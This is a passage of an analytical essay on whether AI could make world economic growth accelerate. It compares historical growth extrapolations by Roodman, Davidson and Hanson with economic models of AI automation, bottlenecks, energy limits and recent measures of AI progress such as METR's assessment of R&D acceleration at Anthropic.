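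The equation also starts from a growth rate of about 7% in 2019, when the actual rate was 2.9%. Historically, the growth rate has risen by about 40% on average each time GWP doubled. If growth is 3% now and follows that pattern exactly, output has to double seven times before growth passes 30%, and those doublings take about 23, 17, 12, 9, 6, 5 and 3 years. An equation that starts at 7% skips the first two doublings, which take up more than half of the total of 75 years.

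Davidson built an alternative that starts from the actual growth rate. He divided the history of GWP into periods in which output grew 1.6-fold, and calculated how much the growth rate changed from each period to the next. To project the future, his model repeatedly picks one of these past changes at random, favouring recent ones, and applies it to the latest growth rate. A slow period therefore lowers growth in all later periods, whereas Roodman's equation returns immediately to its trend. With Davidson's preferred settings, the median date for explosive growth moves to 2093, with a 10% chance that it happens by 2036 and a 15% chance that it never happens.

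The next table shows how much the median date changes with the weight given to old data. With a discount of 0.9, an observation counts 10% less for each halving of GWP going back in time.

| Discount | Weight of 1820 relative to 2000 | Delay with periods of 1.6-fold growth (years) | Delay with periods of twofold growth (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 74% | 4 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 53% | 10 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 26% | 46 | 19 |
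| 0.7 | 5% | 190 | 34 |

Davidson prefers 0.9 or 0.95 and considers 0.8 or less unreasonable, because such low values give overwhelming weight to the last 50 years. The choice depends on a judgement about how relevant ancient history is, which the data can't settle. He also thinks his model overcorrects, since growth might partly return to its old trend. But the model doesn't account for the broken link between output and population, so 2093 is probably still too early for a world without advanced AI.

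### Extending the steps

Hanson reached a more dramatic forecast by treating history as a series of growth modes. In his preferred three-mode version, farming grew about 240 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 150 times as fast as farming. Hunting grew about 160 times as fast as animal brains, which he counts as an earlier mode. If the next mode is faster than industry by one of these factors, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Doubling every two weeks would increase output 67-million-fold in a year.

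Hanson's estimate, which he called "remarkably precise", is precise partly because it relies on a growth rate that has never occurred. His model gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years once the transition from farming is complete, while the world economy now doubles in about 23 years. With the actual figure, industry grows only about 40 times as fast as farming, and the next growth mode's doubling time is between five weeks and seven months. Hanson's four-mode sum gives an even wider range, from under three weeks to four years. Every endpoint of these two ranges except four years would still mean growth of well over 30% a year.

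The timing is even less certain. Hanson assumed that the current mode would last for about as many doublings as an earlier one, and tried several ways of counting them.

| What stays similar between modes | Possible dates for the next transition |
|---|---|
| Growth in world output, four-mode sum | 1963, 2032, 2066, 2162 |
| Growth in world output, three-mode version | 1976, 1996, 2072 |
| Growth of the leading mode itself, three-mode version | 2067, 2075, 2120 |

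Three of the ten dates had passed before Hanson published the paper, and the last date in each row depends on animal brains. When he refitted the three-mode version using only data up to 1900, the midpoint of the industrial transition came out at 2060 instead of 2020. The doubling time for industry hardly changed, so he concluded that estimates of timing were less reliable than estimates of speed. But a stable estimate can still be wrong, and growth has since moved away from the 6.3-year doubling time.

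Davidson doubts that anyone could find a pattern in so few transitions, or that there is one to find. He thinks people who accept Hanson's account of the past should still be very unsure about the next step.

### The argument from ignorance

The case for a possible rise in growth doesn't require the long-run record to follow a pattern. Growth rates have risen greatly before and nobody is sure why, so we can't confidently rule out another rise. Davidson argues that 120 years of steady growth in the leading economies is not enough evidence to do so. Growth of 0.3% in 1400 and 3% around 1900 were both outside the range people had seen until then, so anyone who had treated the previous record as a ceiling would have been wrong both times. Being unable to imagine what would cause the next rise is a weak objection, since people in 1600 could not have imagined modern industry.

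This argument is a sound reply to the claim that 30% growth is impossible because it has never happened. It is a weaker reason to expect such growth by 2100, which would require the annual growth rate to rise tenfold in about 75 years. World growth has never risen that fast in Roodman's series. The sharpest long rise, from 0.8% a year in 1820–70 to 5% in the 1960s, was about sixfold and took more than a century. Replying that rises have come faster over time would rely on the extrapolation that the argument was meant to avoid.

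Being unable to rule out explosive growth this century also doesn't establish how likely it is, since a 1% chance and a 40% chance are both consistent with not ruling it out. The same ignorance makes stagnation or collapse just as hard to rule out.

### Giving most weight to recent growth

Most economists who make projections to 2100 use only data from after 1900. The figures for this period are far better, and income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year. In a 2018 survey by Christensen and colleagues, which Davidson treats as representative, experts expected world income per person to grow by 2.1% a year on average until 2100. None gave more than a 10% chance to average growth above 6% a year.

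The survey is this side's strongest evidence against explosive growth, because experts can allow for a break in the trend. But the survey showed them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000 and didn't mention AI. They rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. The question also concerned average growth, which can hide a late acceleration. If growth stayed at 2% until 2090 and then jumped to 30% for a decade, the average from 2018 to 2100 would be only about 5%.

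Statistical projections are less informative on this point. Two that Davidson examined assume that growth fluctuates around a constant long-run average. They put 30% growth more than 25 standard deviations from the mean, but they would have fitted a constant average even to data that clearly accelerated.

Forecasts that extend recent growth have a mixed record over long periods. On Roodman's figures, someone in 1820 who extended the average growth rate since 1500 would have predicted little more than a third of actual output in 1913. Someone in 1913 who extended the average since 1820 would have predicted about a sixth of actual output in 2019. But someone in 1970 who extended the growth rate of the 1960s would have predicted far too much output. Assuming a steady rate is reasonable for forecasts of a decade or two, but much less reliable over most of a century.

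Economists also lack a good explanation for why growth should stay steady. In most theories where the economy itself produces new technology, growth is constant only if one parameter has exactly the right value, and otherwise it speeds up or fades away. Davidson thinks the semi-endogenous theory from the previous section explains the past century best, because the number of researchers grew roughly exponentially. But that theory predicts slower growth as population levels off. One projection he cites has income per person growing by an average of 0.45% a year until 2100. Together, recent evidence and this theory suggest that growth will slow unless something replaces the researchers that a growing population would have supplied.

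### How much depends on the dispute about the past

Karnofsky used accelerating growth as supporting evidence in *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays arguing that AI could make this century the most important in history. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he considers what would change if the past turned out to be a series of growth modes. In that case, he would replace Roodman's extrapolation with something like Hanson's, which also implies a dramatic acceleration this century, though he admits there is no strong reason to expect the modes to follow a regular pattern. He thinks his conclusions "would still look about right", but the arguments for them would be somewhat weaker.

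Karnofsky mainly uses the record to answer people who say that predicting transformative AI requires exceptionally strong evidence because it would break a pattern of constant growth. He is right that the choice between the two views hardly matters for this purpose, because the growth rate has risen enormously on both.

The dispute matters more for anyone who wants a probability. If growth has changed mode twice since 10,000 BCE, or once every 6,000 years, the chance of another change by 2100 is about 1%. But output has doubled about 16 times over that period, or eight times per change, and at 3% annual growth it will double about three more times by 2100. Counting doublings instead of years puts the chance at about one in three. This higher figure is right only if change depends on how much the economy grows rather than how much time passes. The two sides disagree about something close to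 this, so a growth-mode forecast that uses the higher figure relies on an assumption from the hyperbolic view.

Critics of *The Most Important Century* object that it describes a still-accelerating economy, when growth rates have been falling since the 1960s. The slowdown looks more serious when measured in doublings instead of years. On Roodman's figures, the three doublings of world output after 1960 took roughly 15, 22 and 19 years, whereas his acceleration exponent of 0.55 implies about 15, 11 and 7. If doublings are the right unit for weighing evidence, as Christiano argued, the decades since 1960 count as much as the first 8,000 years of Roodman's series. The critics also complain that the essays neglect the possibility that growth keeps slowing a little each decade.

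The usual reply is that the demographic transition stopped the feedback that drove the acceleration, and that AI could restart it by doing the work of the people who were not born. Critics answer that population isn't the only cause of the slowdown, because innovations per person have also declined.

The reply is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it removes the basis for extrapolating from the long-run record. If the feedback has stopped, the curve no longer describes the present economy, and any forecast of renewed acceleration depends on whether and when AI can replace people.

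### Why the pattern can't supply a date

Roodman's preferred fit contains much less information than 35 independent observations would, because of the copied population figures and runs of errors described earlier. Roodman points out that regions could provide independent tests for the period before 1500, when they had little contact. However, the series for the Americas is too short and uncertain, and Eurasia makes up so much of the world total that analysing it alone changes little. Forecasters therefore have only one history to work from, and it contains two or three large accelerations.

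The date also depends heavily on which quantity one extrapolates. Roodman's model gave a median year of infinity of 2047 when fitted to GWP and 2175, with a standard error of 48 years, when fitted to population. The two series are very similar before 1820, so the difference comes largely from the last two centuries.

The 1960 population forecast extrapolated an acceleration that ended within a decade. Gibbs reported that by the predicted day, many countries were instead worried about low birth rates and shrinking workforces. Roodman wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020 that this failure "should instill humility in anyone trying to predict the human trajectory". His own predicted date has also moved later, from 2031 using data up to 2000 to 2047 with later data included.

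A more basic problem is that a series of output figures contains no information about what would cause the next acceleration. If output had followed the same path in a world where nobody had invented the computer, Roodman's equation would give the same date. Transformative AI might come much sooner than the curve implies, or never, without contradicting the data. The forum post *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* advises against using the model to predict transformative AI because other methods use more of the relevant evidence. It still describes the model as useful for rebutting claims that such a change would be inconsistent with history.

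Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%, and said that on another day he might have chosen anything from 15% to 60%. He first estimated a 45% chance that by 2080 AI could do any job that a highly skilled person can do remotely. He based this on Cotra's forecast of when enough computing power would become affordable, a survey of AI researchers, and his own estimate from how long other ambitious research goals had taken. Those inputs date from 2021 and would need updating for the progress in AI since then. He used the long-run growth record only after estimating this timing, when he judged how such AI would affect the economy.

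## Economic models in which AI makes growth accelerate again

For most of history, extra output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output further. That feedback stopped when richer parents began having fewer children. It could resume if AI systems could do the work of researchers and other workers, because an economy can turn output into more computers regardless of birth rates. Most economists who model this accept the logic, but they disagree about how much work machines must take over before growth speeds up. Their dates for the speed-up range from a few years after AI takes over software research to some time in the next century.

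### The condition for acceleration

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reviewed the arguments for and against. In their simplest model, AI can do every job, so output depends only on technology, A, and the stock of machines, K, which includes the AI workers:

output = A × K^β

Here β is the percentage by which output rises when the stock of machines grows by 1%. It is 1 if doubling the machines doubles output, and lower if something such as land runs short. Technology improves much as in the equation Kremer borrowed from Jones, except that research now depends on spending and not on a number of people:

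growth rate of technology = g × (research spending)^ψ / A^(1−φ)

As before, ψ measures the returns to more research, and 1−φ measures how quickly percentage improvements get harder. Growth accelerates if

β + ψ/(1−φ) > 1

Suppose output rises by 1% for some outside reason. The economy can then buy 1% more machines, which raise output by β%. It can also fund 1% more research, which eventually improves technology by ψ/(1−φ)%. If the two effects add up to more than 1%, each round of reinvestment is bigger than the last.

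Using Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the United States, Erdil and Besiroglu put the second term at about 0.32, so β has to exceed 0.68 for the sum to exceed 1. Today people do most of the work, and investment can't increase their number. Machines and other capital earn roughly 40% of income in American private business, which suggests a β of 0.4 and a sum of 0.72. An extra 1% of output then leads to another 0.72%, then 0.52%, then 0.37%, and the effect dies away. If AI replaced all workers and scarce inputs such as land accounted for only a tenth of output, β would be 0.9 and the sum 1.22. The same 1% would then lead to another 1.22%, then 1.49%, then 1.82%.

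Farming societies could increase their population but not their land, so if land's share was a third, β was about 0.67 and the sum was 0.99. Kremer's model therefore barely accelerates, if at all, when ideas get harder to find as quickly as Bloom and colleagues estimate. An AI economy would comfortably exceed the threshold only if the inputs that can't be increased had a much smaller share than land did.

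Crossing this threshold doesn't make growth fast immediately. With β at 0.9, the acceleration exponent (B) is only about 0.2. An economy growing at 3% a year would then be about 170 years from the singularity, and one already growing at 30% would be about 17 years away. The timing therefore depends heavily on how much growth jumps when AI first replaces workers.

### Copying workers

Growth could jump even if technology stood still. A society needs about two decades to raise and educate a worker, but a company can copy an AI system as soon as it has a computer to run it on. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the economy would grow by more than 30% a year if

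cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. They estimate the cost at about $15,000, from the price of computing in 2023 and a best guess that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At that price, an economy would have to invest 20% of its output, which is ordinary for a rich country.

The result is sensitive to the guess about the brain's computing power. If an AI worker needed ten times as much computing, it would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. If cheaper chips lowered the cost to $7,500, the required investment would fall to about 12% of output. Delays of a few years in building things lower the growth rate only modestly.

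Growth in this model is very fast but exponential, since the rate settles at a constant level. For growth to be super-exponential, AI also has to improve technology. The review's third argument is that if automation multiplied output 14-fold in ten years, growth would average 30% a year over the decade and could then fall back. This requires neither constant copying nor better technology.

Trammell and Korinek (2023) review models of AI and growth in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. Across these models, fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, raises growth dramatically, while automating research alone may not.

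### Automating AI research

AI companies already use AI to help develop the next generation of AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models what happens as AI does more of this work. In this paper, "explosive" means any super-exponential growth, whereas Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth used the word for growth above 30% a year.

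The modeled economy has several research sectors, and progress in one makes research in the others more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments. Automation strengthens these technological links, as well as an economic link in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes super-exponential when the combined feedback outweighs the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

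Links between sectors can push the whole system over the threshold for accelerating growth even when no sector would cross it alone. Suppose a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.7% in software and 0.4% in chips, and a 1% improvement in chips leads to a further 0.7% in chips and 0.4% in software. Alone, each sector's gains would shrink every round, since 0.7 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1%, each gains another 1.1% in the next round, 0.7% from its own improvement and 0.4% from the other's, and progress accelerates.

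In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues assumed that AI did all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. Their model reached a singularity within six years. The six years start once AI does all software research, and the simulation does not estimate when that will happen. They describe the simulation as simple, but it shows that the feedback might work with very little automation in the rest of the economy.

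An earlier Forethought essay, based on mathematical work by two of the same economists, gave a less confident estimate for software alone. It put the probability that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50%. The estimate was 65% for a loop in which AI improves chip technology, and 80% for one in which AI also helps to produce more chips. Factories take longer to build than software takes to write, so the more likely kinds of acceleration are also slower.

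### Tasks that resist automation

Most economists who doubt these forecasts think some tasks, known as weak links, will hold back the rest. In 1986, one faulty seal was enough to destroy the space shuttle Challenger. If production works the same way, making some tasks almost free adds little to output while others stay slow and expensive.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on this. The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Below 1, every task is essential. Suppose machines became infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of all spending, and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by

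(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of US output. Jones and Tonetti assume that paid work someone could do remotely on a computer accounts for about a third.

| σ | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinitely good remote work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (their preferred value) | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 240% |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

These gains are small for infinite productivity, partly because the calculation assumes that displaced workers don't move to other tasks. They would presumably look for other jobs. If they all moved into the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, the labour available for those tasks would double and the 19% gain would become about 48%, which is still far from explosive growth.

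Jones and Tonetti then let automation feed back into research. To measure past automation, they first asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in an industry and judge what share machines performed in each period. For American private business, the share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They ran the model forward from 2020 twice, once with machines improving as they had in business generally and once with all machines improving as quickly as in the computer industry.

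| | Business in general | Computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Strength of feedback (above 1, growth explodes) | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth of income per person | 2.5% in 2075 | 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Income becomes infinite | never | shortly before 2060 |

The first column supports the view that AI will change growth slowly, since income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been without any acceleration. However, a feedback strength of 0.95 is very close to 1, and growth in this model eventually climbs to 19% a year even without exploding. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share of tasks that people still do shrinks by 1.7% a year. By their approximate formula, the model crosses the threshold if that share shrinks by more than 1.75% a year.

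That margin is narrow, given that the estimate of automation's speed came from ChatGPT. If automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the lower bound on machines' advantage over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The paper is strong evidence that weak links can delay an acceleration for decades, but it doesn't establish which side of the threshold the economy is on.

The second column is also less of a forecast than it appears, because the real economy has not been following it. Growth in that version starts at 4.2% in 2020, about twice the actual American rate.

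The long-run outcome depends on whether machines can eventually do the last few tasks. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth rises for a while and then falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. If machines improve at the same rate as in business generally, the two paths look the same for the first 75 years, so economic data would distinguish them far too late to be useful.

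In a passage quoted by the blog Conversable Economist (2026), Jones says that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. American growth nevertheless stayed near 2%. Jones (2026) explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He argues that machines have to take over the vast majority of such tasks before growth speeds up.

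The obvious reply is that AI, unlike a calculator, might be able to choose the matrix. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent super-exponential growth in their model if automation spreads across tasks quickly enough. The blog Bayesian Investor (2026), responding to Jones and Tonetti, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 on the grounds that automation will come earlier than they allow. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces most of the disagreement to weak links.

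Both camps accept that ideas get harder to find. Growth can still explode in Jones and Tonetti's model, which uses the same estimate as Erdil and Besiroglu (1−φ of about 3). So although this objection seriously weakened Kremer's account of past growth, it does little to settle whether AI will make growth accelerate.

### Experiments, energy and regulation

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If a million of them have to share the same chips, most will spend their time waiting. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. One version of the model suggests that they readily can, but a second, which accounts for the growing size of the leading AI models, suggests that they cannot. Ten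 years of data from four companies may be too little to settle the question.

Two researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, listed other possible limits in a note on a paper they had written with seven economists. Developers could run short of training data or of computing power to run their models, or AI could become very good at research without improving much at anything else. Any of these could make an acceleration end early, but the researchers did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They were least certain about how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms.

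Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who cite physical limits rarely say how much growth those limits would permit. Murphy's calculation can be used to make a rough estimate for energy. At 30% a year, output doubles every 2.6 years. If energy use grew at the same rate, it would double 13 times in about 34 years, by which point it would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth. Energy limits would therefore allow a burst of explosive growth but end it within a few decades, unless the economy learned to produce far more from each unit of energy.

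Electricity supply could limit growth sooner. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounted for only part of this. The agency projected 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, just under 3%. Six doublings from the 2024 level would bring data centres' use to roughly the whole world's 2024 consumption. That would take 30 years at the agency's projected growth rate of about 15% a year, or six years if their use doubled every year.

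Governments could also slow growth. Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation more seriously than most of the nine objections they consider, but they think preventing explosive growth altogether would require lasting cooperation between countries. Each country would be tempted to defect, and the falling cost of training AI would give more people the means to do so. Even without stopping AI, a country could delay its effects through rules that were never intended to restrain growth. Licensing rules for doctors or planning rules for power stations, for example, could preserve a weak link for years.

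### Forecasts from economists and other experts

Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and a response by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that raises this to 0.7 points. Erdil and Besiroglu thought the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century was about even, but cautioned against much confidence in that figure. These forecasts cover different periods, so growth could be ordinary until 2035 and still become explosive by 2080.

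Even AI that did all remote work might not be enough to make growth accelerate indefinitely. If remote work earns a third of all income and machines already earn another third, β would be about 0.67 after AI took over the remote work. Adding 0.32 for research gives 0.99, just below the threshold of 1. Robots that could do some of the physical work would raise the total above 1, as would AI that made research much more productive than the American record suggests.

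### Tests for an approaching singularity

William Nordhaus, who compiled the two-century record of computing performance, proposed seven tests to detect an acceleration before it becomes obvious. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) bases them on what should happen if computers were becoming good substitutes for other inputs. For example, capital's share of income should rise, and growth in productivity and wages should speed up. Five of the tests were evidence against an approaching singularity. The two in favour were the rising share of income going to capital and the rising share of capital devoted to information technology. When Nordhaus extrapolated those two trends, a singularity was still about a century or more away.

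Jones and Tonetti's data partially update one test, which looks at capital's share of income. In American private business, that share was 35% in 1950, 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023. At the pace since 2000, it would reach 100% around 2170.

This test can miss a growth explosion. In one version of Jones and Tonetti's model, machines take over almost all tasks while capital's share stays near 37%, because each automated task becomes so cheap that it takes up less of total spending. Growth still becomes infinite if machines improve quickly enough. Faster productivity growth is a more reliable sign, but it may appear only when the acceleration is well under way.

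### Whether AI progress is speeding up

We need to distinguish speed from acceleration in AI, just as we did for population, because people often treat AI's long run of rapid improvement as proof that it is accelerating.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look so far. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models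 from all developers lowered the central estimate to 1.4.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

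If the guess is right, the feedback that the models describe already exists, but its strength is uncertain. Even a loop that returns only 0.72% for every 1% put in speeds up progress for a while before the effect fades, so one doubling of the rate isn't enough to tell it apart from a loop that returns 1.22%.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that three of four measures of capability, including its own index of many benchmarks, had sped up compared with a straight line fitted from 2023. Two straight lines fitted the data best, one for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. This looks more like Hanson's change of mode than a smooth hyperbola, although several curves fitted individual measures nearly as well.

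Another of those measures is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, it was growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, compared with threefold before 2024, so its doubling time had fallen from between seven and eight months to less than four. The post forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once the new training method behind reasoning models could no longer be scaled up cheaply.

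Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* was similarly cautious earlier in 2026. Todd thought that one exceptional model might reflect an unusually large training run, and that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive but probably not enough to speed up the whole field. METR's later findings make an acceleration at Anthropic more likely than it looked then.

The supply of AI hardware is still growing fast, but its growth rate has fallen. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. If capabilities are accelerating anyway, better algorithms must be contributing more, which fits METR's account. AI companies may therefore come to depend on the loop that runs through software alone, which is the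 one most in doubt.

### A few years against ten thousand

These series cover only a few years of one technology, so they cannot confirm that human capacity has been accelerating since farming began. A doubling of the pace between 2025 and 2026 would be consistent with long-run hyperbolic growth, the start of a new growth mode, or a one-off gain from reasoning models.

Progress in computing has accelerated before without accelerating economic growth. By Nordhaus's figures, the computing power a dollar buys began growing more than four times as fast in the mid-1980s, but world output grew no faster in the 1990s than in the 1980s.

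An AI-driven growth explosion would not settle the argument about past growth. It would show that machines can restore a feedback that falling birth rates had broken, but not how fast farming populations grew in 3000 BCE, or whether the growth rate before 1700 rose slowly or stayed flat. AI would bear on the long-run trend only if it raised the growth rate of world output, which is still about 3% a year.
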